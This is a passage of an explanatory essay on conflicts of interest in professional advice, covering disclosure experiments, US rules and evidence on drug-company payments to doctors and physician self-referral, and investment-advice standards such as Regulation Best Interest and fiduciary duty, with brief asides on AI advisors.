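One proposed explanation for the extra inflation is strategic exaggeration. An advisor who wants the client to say $20, and expects her to take $4 off whatever he suggests, will suggest $24. Loewenstein and colleagues admit that this is not entirely logical, because an advisor who cared only about money should have been exaggerating as much as he could even before the disclosure. In one of the follow-up studies in the 2011 paper, many of the advisors who changed their advice after a disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they thought clients would dismiss anything too obviously inflated.

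The other explanation is moral licensing, in which disclosure relieves the advisor's guilt about misleading the client. Exaggeration starts to feel fair because the client has been warned. Such guilt would explain why advisors held back before the disclosure. In another of the 2011 studies, participants judged deliberately misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came before it.

Clients find it hard to disregard a number once they have seen it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

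Participants in these experiments generally knew when they were exaggerating, whereas a surgeon may sincerely believe in the operation that earns him a fee. Cain argues that disclosure is less effective against such unintentional bias, because most people think of a conflict of interest as a temptation to lie. A patient who is sure her surgeon is honest therefore sees no reason to discount his advice. This is plausible, but it also limits what we can learn from the experiments about moral licensing, since an advisor who believes his own advice has no guilt to relieve. Conflicted advisors privately valued the coin jars more highly than other advisors did, which hints at self-persuasion, although the difference could easily be chance.

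### Pressure to follow advice the client distrusts

A client may also follow advice that she knows is bad. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments. In the first, members of the public in Pittsburgh chose between two dice to roll for small prizes. In a trial run, 98% of people preferred die A, whose prizes included a $20 Amazon voucher, to die B. Clients could see both lists of prizes, so they didn't need an expert. Conflicted advisors got to roll for a prize themselves only if the client chose B, and most of them recommended it. Some had to write on the advice form that choosing B was in their own interest, and others had to keep quiet about it. The client then chose while the advisor watched.

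When the advisor recommended B, 53% of clients chose it without a disclosure and 81% with one. Clients who received a disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but they also felt more pressure to help the advisor and more discomfort about turning him down. Sah and colleagues compare this to meeting a beggar in the street, where a person may give money but would rather have avoided the encounter. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that clients also comply because refusing the advice after a disclosure can look like an accusation of dishonesty.

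The prizes were small, so people lost little by giving in. But when Sah and colleagues raised the top prize to a $50 voucher, the effect was larger. Compliance rose from 36% without disclosure to 82% with it. When only the advisor knew one of the prizes on each die, disclosure raised compliance from 64% to 87%.

The first experiment also produced some evidence of moral licensing. Advisors whose client chose B could pick either die for themselves. Of those who had disclosed their conflict, 62% picked A, the die they had usually steered the client away from, compared with 33% of those who had kept it secret. Sah and colleagues suggest that advisors who had kept the conflict secret picked B partly to persuade themselves that they had given good advice, while those who had disclosed it felt no need to. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant in the experiment with higher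 stakes.

Sah and colleagues then looked for ways to reduce the pressure:

- **Disclosure by someone else.** When the client's written instructions revealed the conflict instead of the advisor, compliance fell from 84% to 52%. In a further experiment it was 92% when the advisor disclosed the conflict himself, 72% when the instructions did so and the client knew that he knew, and 47% when she knew that he didn't.
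- **A chance to reconsider.** With disclosure, 88% of clients chose B in front of the advisor. Once he had left and they could change their minds, 50% stuck with it.
- **A private choice.** When the advisor left before the client chose, 59% followed his advice after a disclosure. Without a disclosure, only 15% did.

The last figure shows that privacy does not remove the effect. The advisor would still learn the client's choice a few days later, from whether he received a voucher, and this may explain some of the remaining pressure. Disclosure by someone else worked better, but it mostly seems to have undone the harm, since 52% is about the same as the 53% who followed the advice in the first experiment with no disclosure. Much of the pressure came from dealing with another person, so a label on a chatbot's answer may produce less of it.

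### When disclosure helps

Disclosure can help a client who also has access to an unconflicted advisor. In another part of the 2011 research, people discounted a conflicted advisor's advice more when they could compare it with advice from an unconflicted one. But Loewenstein and colleagues found that this worked only under nearly ideal conditions, in which clients received both pieces of advice at the same time and knew which advisor had the conflict, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. Robertson also found that disclosure helped when unbiased advice was available, but that people were poor judges of when they needed it. He therefore suggests requiring or subsidising second opinions.

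Clients might also learn from experience. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, an experiment by Koch and Schmidt suggests that many rounds of feedback can teach people how to react to a disclosure. Sah and colleagues say that if an advisor's reputation matters, dealing repeatedly with the same client may make him less biased. Neither effect appeared in the house-price experiment, where clients kept the same advisor and learned two of the sale prices before the end. The experiment's four houses may be too few to learn from, but most people buy fewer than that in a lifetime. Not all studies of reputation point to a benefit, either. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) is subtitled "More Evidence on the Perverse Effects of Disclosure".

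Penalties gave better results. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, paired 101 advisors with 101 investors. Each investor had $10 and could invest any part of it in an asset. Her stake doubled if she guessed a hidden number to within 10, and halved if she didn't. The advisor knew that the number lay between 26 and 50, so his honest suggestion would have been 38. He earned more the higher she guessed, but only if she invested something. In some sessions, the investor could also choose in advance that, if she lost money, she would pay $1 to have the advisor fined $2.50 for advice that was off by more than 10.

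| | Average distance of advice from 38 | Investor's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, no fines | 20 | $9.30 |
| Fines only | 20 | $10.20 |
| Disclosure only | 15 | $11.20 |
| Disclosure and fines | 10 | $13.40 |

In Church and Kuang's experiment, unlike the coin-jar experiment, disclosure alone did not make the advice worse. Church and Kuang think this is because the investor could walk away. When there were no fines, all investors put money into the asset if the conflict was not disclosed, but 22% put in nothing if it was, which cost the advisor his bonus. Their finding is also a reason for caution about the coin-jar result. Loewenstein helped run all the experiments described above in which advisors exaggerated more after a disclosure, and Church and Kuang, working separately, did not find that effect.

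Fines made a clear difference only when combined with disclosure, presumably because advisors did not expect an unsuspecting investor to punish them. Advisors seem to have feared the fine more than they needed to. Pushing an investor's guess up by 20 earned an advisor $0.80, while the expected penalty was less than $0.40 because only 15% of the investors who knew about the conflict chose to use the fine. The threat was also unusually clear, since the rules defined bad advice exactly and an advisor who gave it was certain to be punished if the investor chose to use the fine.

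The most encouraging results come from advisors who could refuse the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) asked clients to estimate how many dots in a large grid were filled in. The clients saw only a small corner of the grid, while their advisors knew the answer. In the first experiment, every advisor earned more if the client guessed too high, and disclosure again made the advice more biased. Advisors overstated the number by an average of 92 dots when the conflict was disclosed and 29 when it was secret.

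In the second experiment, advisors could choose how they were paid. They could take $10 if the client guessed at least 100 dots too high, which put their interests in conflict with hers, or $5 if she was within 10 dots of the right answer, which aligned them. When the choice would stay secret, 63% took the $10 option, but only 33% did when they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, their advice was 8 dots too high on average instead of 62, and clients were right 35% of the time instead of 14% and earned $1.73 instead of $0.71.

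Most of the advisors who refused the conflict gave an ethical reason, and they earned less on average than those who accepted it. A third experiment suggests that the law may not always need to require disclosure. Among 248 university alumni acting as advisors, 39% accepted the conflict when it would stay secret, 16% when they had to disclose it, and 23% when they could choose whether to disclose it. In the last case, clients were told if their advisor had chosen not to disclose, which served as a warning.

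Disclosure worked in these experiments mainly by changing which conflicts of interest advisors accepted, so clients had less bias to correct. It can work this way only when the advisor can avoid the conflict. A doctor can turn down gifts from a drug company, but a surgeon paid for each operation cannot easily give up the fee.

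## Drug-company payments to doctors: public registers and bans

US law treats a doctor's stake differently depending on where it comes from. If a drug company buys a doctor lunch while its sales representative describes a new pill, the company usually only has to report the cost to a public register. If it pays her $30 for each prescription, both commit a crime. If she sends patients for scans at a clinic she owns, she may be breaking the law even if they needed every scan. Researchers have used these differences to compare publishing a stake with removing it, in real prescribing rather than coin-jar experiments.

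### The three rules

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report what they give to doctors and teaching hospitals. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, publishes the reports in an online register called Open Payments. For 2026, according to CMS's *Data Collection*, companies must report any payment of $13.82 or more, and smaller payments if they total more than $138.13 over the year.

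Companies reported $14.67 billion in payments and investments for 2025, the latest year covered by CMS's *Data Overview*, up from CMS's total of $13.18 billion for 2024. Research accounted for $9.50 billion, and general payments, such as meals, speaking fees and consulting fees, for $3.92 billion. The other $1.25 billion was shares and other investments that doctors or their families held in the companies. The register lists 667,898 doctors.

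Doctors have 45 days to check their entries before publication, but they must settle any dispute with the company themselves. CMS says in *Open Payments*, its guide to the programme, that it takes no view on which payments create a conflict of interest. Unlike *Moore*, the Act does not require doctors to tell patients anything, so a patient who wants to know about payments has to look her doctor up.

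The other two rules, the Anti-Kickback Statute and the Stark law, forbid the stake. The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly offer or accept anything of value in return for referring patients or ordering products when a federal health programme pays the bill. Because prosecutors have to prove intent, a company can often defend a payment as a fee for genuine work. The Stark law bars doctors from referring Medicare patients for certain services, including laboratory tests, scans and radiotherapy, to a business in which they or their close relatives have a financial interest. It applies whatever the doctor's intentions, but it has many exceptions.

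### Do payments change what doctors prescribe?

Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?*, reviewed 36 studies. In 30 of them, every analysis linked payments to more prescribing of the paying company's drug, more prescribing of branded drugs or higher costs. The other six had mixed results, but each found a link in at least one analysis. Lexchin (2026), in *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, describes a study that found a link even for small payments. Doctors who had accepted meals worth $20 or less from the maker of a leading brand prescribed that brand more often, in all four types of drug studied.

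Payments and prescribing could be linked even if payments had no influence. Sales representatives may take lunch to doctors who already prescribe their drug, and doctors who admire a drug may be happy to both prescribe it and give paid talks about it. Mitchell and colleagues think the payments probably do affect prescribing, because nine studies looked at timing and found evidence that prescribing rose after payments, and 25 found that larger or more frequent payments were associated with more prescribing. The timing is better evidence, since a company would spend the most on the doctors who prescribe the most even if payments had no effect. They also judged that 21 of the 36 studies had a serious risk of bias.

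Even if payments change prescribing, patients may not be worse off. An earlier review, *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, covered 19 studies, 15 of which consistently linked promotion to inappropriate, lower-quality or costlier prescribing. None of them measured the effect on patients' health.

### What happened when payments became public

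To estimate the effect of a disclosure law, researchers compare doctors under the law with similar doctors elsewhere. If branded prescriptions fall by 10% where the law applies and by 4% where it doesn't, they attribute a fall of about 6% to the law. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

The first state laws seem to have done little. Pham-Kanter and colleagues studied laws that Maine and West Virginia passed in 2004, and Medical Economics reports their results. In Maine, the branded share of prescriptions for statins, which lower cholesterol, fell by 0.8 percentage points relative to New Hampshire and 5.3 points relative to Rhode Island. The result can therefore depend heavily on the comparison state. They found little or no effect in West Virginia when they compared it with Kentucky and Delaware.

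But these were poor tests of publicity. Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2025), in *From symbolism to substance*, note that Maine gave the public no access to its data until 2010, and then released only totals, while West Virginia offered limited access and hardly enforced its law. Massachusetts went much further in 2009. Its register named each doctor, anyone could search it, and companies could be fined up to $5,000 for each payment they knowingly failed to report.

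Chao and Larkin's *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* (2022) compared Massachusetts doctors with doctors in four other states, using four years of prescriptions for 262 drugs. Massachusetts doctors cut their branded prescriptions by 6.4% relative to the others, according to a later summary by Li and colleagues. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda's *Let the Sunshine In* (2020) also found a decline when it compared doctors in counties on either side of the Massachusetts border. The size of that decline is unclear. The journal publisher INFORMS's summary, *Are Disclosure Laws Having an Impact on the Physician Pattern of Prescribing*, puts it at 46% to 54% for branded statins, while Li and colleagues cite 11% from the same study. The lower figure is closer to what others have found.

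Publicity may not explain the whole effect of the Massachusetts law, which also banned most gifts and made companies adopt a code of conduct. The federal Act is a cleaner test of publicity because it publishes payments without forbidding any. In *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (2022), Li, Wu and colleagues compared 700 doctors in Massachusetts and Vermont, which already had disclosure laws, with 549 just across the border in New York, New Hampshire and Rhode Island, where the federal Act changed more. After companies had to start recording payments in August 2013, new prescriptions for branded statins fell by about 7% in the second group relative to the first. Nearly all of this came from the third of doctors with the highest drug spending, among whom the fall was about 15%.

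The most recent test found almost no effect. In 2021 the register began to cover nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who can also prescribe. Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, used Medicare records on 1.25 million prescribers to compare them with doctors, who were already covered. The share of generic drugs in the newly covered prescribers' prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points relative to doctors, or about one prescription in 435. They had less room for improvement, because 85% of their prescriptions were already generic. They also had less money at stake, since those who received industry payments got about $500 a year on average, compared with $2,700 for doctors.

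### Why publication had an effect

Prescriptions for branded statins fell before CMS put any names online, so patients reacting to the published data can't have caused the fall. Li and colleagues found that by August 2014, the month before publication, these prescriptions were 10.9% lower than in November 2011, relative to the comparison group. They changed little afterwards. Prescribing in Massachusetts also fell before the state released its first data. Chao and Larkin suggest that some doctors gave up payments or changed their prescribing to avoid looking biased. This fits Sah and Loewenstein's dot-counting experiment, in which many advisors turned down a conflict of interest that they would have had to disclose.

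Payments also fell, at least for travel. Cheng and colleagues found that when the federal Act took effect, travel payments from four large drug companies dropped by 44% in a state with no earlier law, relative to Massachusetts. They infer that the Massachusetts law had already produced a cut of about that size. They found no such gap between the state with no earlier law and Maine, Minnesota or West Virginia, which suggests that the weaker laws in those three states had not reduced payments.

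Doctors with the most lucrative industry ties seem to have kept them. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2017), in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, found that heavy prescribers kept receiving high consulting and speaking fees after disclosure. Lexchin reports that the share of US doctors taking industry money fell between 2014 and 2018, but the total paid stayed about the same, and doctors who received more than $50,000 a year continued to get as much or more.

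It is less clear whether the doctors paid most by drug companies changed their prescribing. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* describes an analysis by Chao and Larkin of doctors at academic medical centres (hospitals attached to medical schools). The highest-paid group showed no significant change. In the federal study, however, the doctors who cut back most were those receiving the most, an average of $3,730 each. A register works only on someone who would be embarrassed to appear in it, which for an AI advisor would have to be the developer or deployer.

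### What happened when hospitals restricted sales visits

Between 2006 and 2012, some academic medical centres restricted visits by drug-company sales representatives. Larkin, Ang and colleagues studied 19 of these centres, in five states, in *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (2017). They used 16 million prescriptions in eight drug classes to compare 2,126 doctors at the centres with 24,593 similar doctors who faced no such policy.

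Before the policies, the average promoted drug had 19.3% of the prescriptions in its class. Its share then fell by 1.67 percentage points, or about a twelfth, relative to the comparison group. The average unpromoted drug gained 0.84 points, and nearly all unpromoted drugs were generics.

Enforcement seems to have mattered a great deal. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven centres that restricted gifts, limited representatives' access to the building and set up a way to enforce the rules. It changed significantly at only one of the eight centres that left out at least one of these measures.

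The centres chose their own policies, so the strictest ones may also have been encouraging generics in other ways. Larkin acknowledged in *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps' Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior* (Rea, 2017) that the study could not prove causation. He also said that no centre had stopped the visits entirely, and that the most common measure was a ban on meals and other small gifts. The study therefore covers policies that removed only part of the doctors' stake.

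The fall of about 9% in the market share of promoted drugs and the fall of about 7% in branded statins under the federal Act measure different things in different groups of doctors, so they don't show which remedy works better. King and Bearman (2017) compared the remedies more directly in *Gifts and influence*, tracking how quickly doctors took up four new psychiatric drugs in states that banned gifts, states that only required disclosure and states that did neither. Disclosure reduced prescribing significantly less than gift bans and restrictions did.

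Lexchin goes further and says there is no evidence that Open Payments has affected prescribing at all. This claim overlooks the study by Li and colleagues, though its results come from one class of drug in a few counties. The evidence favours bans, but publishing payments probably has some effect where they are large enough to matter and prescribing still has room to improve.

### When the doctor owns the machine

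A doctor who owns a treatment machine has a much bigger stake than one who accepts a free lunch. The Stark law covers radiotherapy, but an exception for "in-office ancillary services" lets doctors refer patients for many services within their own practice. Some urology groups bought equipment for intensity-modulated radiation therapy (IMRT), an expensive treatment for prostate cancer, and used the exception to refer their own patients for it.

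The economist Jean Mitchell studied the effect in 2013 using Medicare claims from 2005 to 2010. She matched 35 urology groups that acquired the equipment with 35 private groups that did not. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the owners' use of IMRT rose from 13.1% of patients to 32.3%, while the other groups' use rose from 14.3% to 15.6%. The owners' increase was 17.9 percentage points larger. She also compared 11 groups of owners with urologists employed at 11 major cancer centres. The owners' use rose from 9% to 42%, while use at the cancer centres stayed at about 8%.

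Jean Mitchell did not judge whether individual patients needed the treatment. Some groups may also have bought the machines because they already planned to use more IMRT. Imaging Technology News (2013) reported that an association of urologists called the data flawed. But the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found the same pattern nationally. From 2006 to 2010, IMRT services for prostate cancer rose from about 80,000 to 366,000 among groups that referred patients to themselves and declined among the rest, although some of the rise came from more groups becoming owners.

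According to Financial Advisor, owners treated men of 80 and over as aggressively as younger men with early cancer, which makes an innocent explanation harder to believe. Prostate cancer usually grows slowly, so a man of that age may get the side effects of radiation, such as erection and urinary problems, without living long enough to benefit.

Here the exception nearly nullified the rule. Jean Mitchell said it was unclear why the exception covered radiotherapy, which is the main treatment and not an addition to one. The GAO recommended only that CMS identify and monitor these referrals, and the federal health department, which oversees CMS, disagreed with that recommendation.

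### What a ban might cost

Sales representatives also give doctors information about new drugs. In an editorial on the study by Larkin and colleagues, Colette DeJong and Adams Dudley warned of the risks of restricting visits without replacing this information (quoted in Psychiatric News, *Restrictions on Pharma Detailing Found to Impact Prescribing Patterns*, 2017). Some evidence supports their concern. The review *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* found that doctors took up new medicines more slowly in places that restricted visits or gifts. UCLA Anderson Review also mentions a study in which news of a new drug's harmful side effects spread faster among doctors with industry ties.

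Slower uptake is a loss only if the new drug is better than the old ones. In *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing*, King, Essick and colleagues found that doctors trained at 14 US medical schools with gift limits were less likely to prescribe two of three new psychiatric drugs. King told Formulary Watch that all three relied on active ingredients already on the market, so patients probably missed little, and that the effect on truly innovative drugs was unknown. King and Bearman's comparison of states is more reassuring on this point. When a relatively beneficial drug arrived in a state that banned gifts, doctors learned about it from each other instead.

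Chao and Larkin also tested the objection that payments mainly buy time to explain new drugs. If that were true, a disclosure law that discourages payments should reduce prescriptions of the newest drugs most, because doctors know least about them. The Massachusetts law affected prescriptions of the newest drugs less than those of older ones.

A bigger worry is that some patients may have ended up with no drug at all. Under the federal Act, branded statin prescriptions fell but generic ones did not rise to replace them. If this happened because doctors stopped giving statins to people who didn't need them, the remaining statin patients should have been sicker on average, but Li and colleagues found almost no change in their health risks. They therefore could not rule out that some people who needed a statin went without. The hospital study can't settle this either, because it measured each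 drug's share of prescriptions and not the total.

Some payments also support work that benefits patients. Nearly two-thirds of the money in Open Payments is for research. According to Healthcare Brew, the American Medical Association stresses that industry payments do not necessarily imply undue influence. The bans in these studies applied to gifts and sales visits, which a hospital can restrict without giving up clinical trials. A consulting fee is harder to classify because it can both pay for real expertise and reward a doctor for prescribing the company's drugs.

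None of the three rules removes the ordinary fee a doctor earns for treating a patient herself. A surgeon who recommends an operation and then performs it is not listed in Open Payments for doing so. Her fee is not a kickback, and her recommendation is not an illegal referral. Larkin and Loewenstein argued in a commentary published alongside the hospital study that doctors should receive a salary instead of such fees.

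## Investment advice: suitability, best-interest rules and commission bans

In investment advice, too, the conflict of interest often comes from the advisor's ordinary pay, because many advisors charge clients nothing directly and earn their income from commissions on the products they sell. US regulators have responded mainly by raising the standard that the advice must meet, while Britain and Australia have banned the commissions.

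### One annuity under three standards

An annuity is a contract in which a client pays an insurance company and later receives an income. Suppose a 60-year-old with $100,000 in savings can choose between two variable annuities, whose value depends on the investment funds inside them. Annuity H costs her 3% a year and pays the seller $7,000, while Annuity L costs her 2% a year and pays the seller $2,000. They are otherwise the same, and the advisor recommends H.

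Until 2020, a broker who did this had to satisfy FINRA's suitability rule. If an annuity made sense for someone of the client's age, wealth and need for cash, recommending H probably met the rule, even though L was cheaper. Choosing H for the sake of the commission broke the rule, but a regulator would have had to work out why the broker chose it.

Since June 2020, the sale has come under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, which creates four obligations:

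1. Disclosure. The broker must tell the client in writing, before or when he makes the recommendation, about the material facts, including the conflict of interest that the commission creates.
2. Care. He must understand the product's risks, rewards and costs, and have a reasonable basis for believing that it is in this client's best interest. The SEC expects him to consider reasonably available alternatives.
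3. Conflict of interest. His firm must have written policies for identifying its conflicts and for disclosing or eliminating them, and must reduce those that tempt individual brokers. It could, for instance, pay its brokers the same for selling H or L.
4. Compliance. The firm must adopt and enforce policies designed to make it follow the whole regulation.

The care obligation is the main obstacle to recommending H. The broker would need a reason to prefer H, such as a guarantee that L lacks, and in this example he has none. Telling the client about the $7,000 would not be enough, because he has to meet each obligation separately. The regulation does not require the client to consent to the conflict.

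The third standard applies to investment advisors in the narrow legal sense, meaning firms and people who give investment advice for pay and are covered by the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. They are fiduciaries, and the SEC explains in its 2019 interpretation that their duty of care requires them to ask about the client's finances, experience and goals, and to investigate an investment before recommending it. Cost is one factor among many. An advisor may recommend the more expensive of two products for a good reason, and breaches the duty by recommending the cheapest without further analysis.

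Such an advisor usually charges a yearly percentage of the money he manages instead of a commission. If he charges 1%, he earns $1,000 a year while he manages the client's $100,000, and may earn nothing once she moves it into an annuity. So he has a reason to advise against both H and L, even when an annuity would suit her.

| | Suitability rule | Regulation Best Interest | Investment advisor's fiduciary duty |
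|---|---|---|---|
| What the advice must do | Fit the client | Serve her best interest | Serve her best interest |
| Must the client consent to the conflict? | No | No | Yes, if the advisor keeps it |
| Must the advisor keep watch afterwards? | No | Only if he agreed to | Yes, in a continuing relationship |

These standards cover variable annuities because US law treats them as securities. Most fixed annuities, which promise a set rate of interest, come under state insurance law instead.

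### What disclosure and consent can cure

The leading case on the investment advisor's duty is *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). The firm sold an investment newsletter. On several occasions it bought shares in a company, recommended them to its subscribers as a long-term investment, and sold its own when the price rose. It did not tell the subscribers about its trades. The US Supreme Court held that this concealment could be fraud under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The SEC did not have to prove that the firm meant to hurt its subscribers or that any of them had lost money.

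The Court read the Act as an attempt "to eliminate, or at least to expose" conflicts of interest, so the SEC lets an advisor keep a stake if the client knows about it and consents. The advice must still be in the client's best interest. An advisor who discloses the $7,000 and obtains consent may take the money, but he may not recommend H when L is the same product at a lower price.

The disclosure also has to be specific. An advisor who already receives a commission cannot say that he "may" receive one, and the SEC has brought cases against firms that did this. A client cannot waive the fiduciary duty as a whole, however sophisticated she is.

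The rules on consent are looser. An advisor need not check that a particular client understood the disclosure, and the client can consent implicitly by staying with him. This is close to the practice that Koch wants to end in medicine. But the SEC does not let an advisor rely on consent if he knew, or should have known, that the client did not understand the conflict. If a conflict is too complicated to explain to an ordinary client, the advisor must eliminate it or reduce it until he can explain it.

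Some firms doubted that any conflict of interest is impossible to disclose fully. The fund manager Allianz told the SEC that it had never encountered one. The coin-jar experiments suggest that whether a conflict can be fully disclosed is the wrong test, since even clear disclosure did not protect clients in those experiments.

### Judging advice by what the advisor knew

Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to act in the client's best interest "at the time the recommendation is made". An investment advisor's duty likewise depends on whether he reasonably believed, after adequate inquiry, that his advice was in the client's best interest. If the client misled him about her finances, the SEC does not hold him responsible for advice that relied on what she said.

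Palkowski's *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* explains that when a trustee hands investment decisions to an agent, courts ask whether the trustee chose the agent carefully, set clear limits and kept reviewing the agent's work. One Pennsylvania court held that a trustee who does all this is not responsible for the agent's investment decisions. Palkowski thinks the same test would let trustees delegate to an AI system, although they would find it harder to show they had chosen carefully if nobody can explain how the system reaches its decisions.

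An investment's performance therefore does not determine whether the advisor breached his duty. If he recommends H and the funds inside it double in value, he has still breached his duty, even though the client is richer. She would have been richer still with L. If he recommends L after proper inquiry and the market then falls by 30%, he has not breached his duty.

A reward based on investment outcomes would reverse the ranking of those two recommendations. Luck averages out over many clients if each client's luck is independent, but clients who invest in the same years are exposed to the same market. A model trained during a long boom could therefore learn that risky advice is good.

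An investment advisor who has a continuing relationship with a client also has to keep his advice up to date. If the client retires or marries, or the tax law changes, he may have to ask about her circumstances again. Advice that was right when he gave it can become wrong after such a change, and his fault is then the failure to review it.

### The Labor Department's two attempts

Much of the money that goes into annuities comes from workplace retirement plans, which the US Labor Department oversees. In 2016 the department finalised a rule that made brokers fiduciaries when they advised on retirement accounts. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2018.

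The department tried again in 2024, with a rule that would have covered many one-off recommendations, such as advice to move a workplace pension into an annuity. Two federal courts in Texas blocked the rule that July, before it took effect, and the department abandoned its appeal in November 2025. A test from 1975 therefore still applies. Under it, a seller of investments becomes a fiduciary only if, among other things, he advises the plan or saver regularly and both sides understand that his advice will be a primary basis for decisions. Someone who sells a client one annuity and never advises her again will usually not be a fiduciary.

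### Whether a stricter duty improves the advice

Researchers were able to study how brokers responded to the 2016 rule, even though it lasted only a short time. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) examines variable annuities. Insurers typically pay brokers more to sell the more expensive ones. Before the rule, sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

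Sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52% between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*. Sales of all variable annuities fell by 19% over the same period, from $32 billion to $26 billion. The department did not finalise its rule until April 2016, so brokers and insurers reacted before they had to comply, much as doctors cut branded statin prescriptions before the payments they received became public. Insurers also offered more low-cost annuities. These changes outlasted the rule, partly because Regulation Best Interest followed it.

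A comparison of one year with the next cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the stock market. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, instead compared US states where judge-made law already treats brokers as fiduciaries with states where it does not. Using records of individual sales of deferred annuities, which begin paying out some years after purchase, they found that the duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points. If that is a yearly gain, $100,000 earning 4.25% instead of 4% would grow to about $230,000 over 20 years instead of $219,000.

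The duty also reduced affected firms' entry into the market by 16%. Opponents of fiduciary rules have long argued that the rules mainly add paperwork, which drives out good and bad firms alike. Suppose a firm earns $3,000 from selling a good annuity and $5,000 from selling a bad one. A compliance department that costs $100,000 a year may put a small firm out of business, but it does not change which annuity the remaining firms prefer to sell. If the duty instead adds an expected $2,500 in legal costs to each bad sale, the good annuity becomes more profitable.

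Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to separate the two effects and found that both mattered. In their simulations, each further tightening of the duty improved the quality of advice. This is good evidence against the claim that the duty is only a burden. It is weaker evidence about how the duty affects people who might get no advice because fewer firms entered the market.

For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent trained actors to pose as clients of financial advisors in the Boston area. Some said they had been buying whatever had recently gone up, a habit that tends to lose money but generates sales for the advisor. Others presented a diversified portfolio of cheap index funds, which track a market and earn the advisor little. The advisors tended to encourage buying recent winners, and they steered even the clients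 with index funds towards actively managed funds, in which a manager picks the investments for a higher fee.

The pattern closely fits the advisors' financial interests, but an advisor who recommends an expensive fund to a stranger may want the commission or may believe in the fund.

### Advisors who buy what they recommend

Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2018), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, separated these explanations by looking at what advisors bought for themselves. Two Canadian firms gave them the trading records of 488,263 clients from 1999 to 2013 and the personal accounts of 3,276 of their advisors. The advisors earned commissions and could recommend almost any mutual fund. Canadian law required them to deal fairly and make suitable recommendations, but did not make them fiduciaries.

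| | Clients | Advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Money in index funds and other passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Yearly charges of the funds they held | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Rank of the funds they bought by the previous year's return (100 is best) | 60 | 63 |
| Turnover outside retirement accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Yearly return compared with a market benchmark, after all fees and commissions | about −3.2% | about −3.0% |

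The advisors made the same mistakes with their own money as with their clients', often to a greater degree. They bought expensive funds that had recently done well, and traded more often than their clients. The commissions they earned on their own purchases raised their returns to about the same level as their clients'. Without those commissions, the average advisor would have done better by copying his clients' portfolios.

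Clients might have chosen such funds on their own, so Linnainmaa and colleagues also had to show that advisors influenced their choices. They looked at clients whose advisors had died, retired or left the business. Most of these clients moved as a group to the same new advisor, so few had picked one who shared their tastes. The advisor's identity still explained much of the variation in the fees they paid. Clients of the same advisor also tended to buy the same fund in the same month, and the advisor often bought it for himself at about the same time.

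Several findings suggest that advisors do not hold expensive funds just so they can tell clients, "I own this myself." Clients could not see an advisor's account unless he showed it to them. Advisors with the largest personal portfolios, who had the most to lose from buying funds for show, invested even more like their clients than other advisors did. Advisors who left the industry no longer had clients to persuade, yet they kept chasing past returns and buying expensive funds.

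Most of the Canadian advisors seem to have held their beliefs before they joined the industry, since their trading habits showed no systematic change between then and the time they left. This is evidence against the possibility, also raised by the coin-jar experiment, that commissions shaped what they believed.

Those beliefs affected clients' returns. Linnainmaa and colleagues ranked advisors by the pre-fee return on their personal portfolios. Clients of the bottom tenth earned 1.6 percentage points less a year than clients of the top tenth.

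### Why a duty of loyalty misses them

An advisor who has bought the fund he recommends for his own retirement can answer a client's accusation of disloyalty by saying that he treated her exactly as he treated himself. He can also disclose his commission truthfully and obtain her consent. She may well trust him more if she learns that he owns the fund. If the commission is removed, he will still recommend the fund because he thinks it is the best one.

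In 2015 the White House Council of Economic Advisers concluded that eliminating conflicted advice would add one percentage point a year to the returns on retirement accounts. Linnainmaa and colleagues argue that the gain may be smaller than policymakers hope, because some advisors believe in the bad advice they give, and removing their conflicts of interest would not by itself change their minds.

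The duty of care looks better suited to the problem, since it requires a belief to be reasonable as well as sincere. An advisor who recommends a fund charging 2.4% a year ought to know the research on whether such funds earn back their charges. But a court or regulator is likely to judge his competence partly by what other advisors do, and in Canada nearly all of them were doing the same thing. Index funds had only about 1.5% of the Canadian mutual-fund market. American patients faced the same difficulty when courts judged a doctor's disclosures by what other doctors customarily disclosed.

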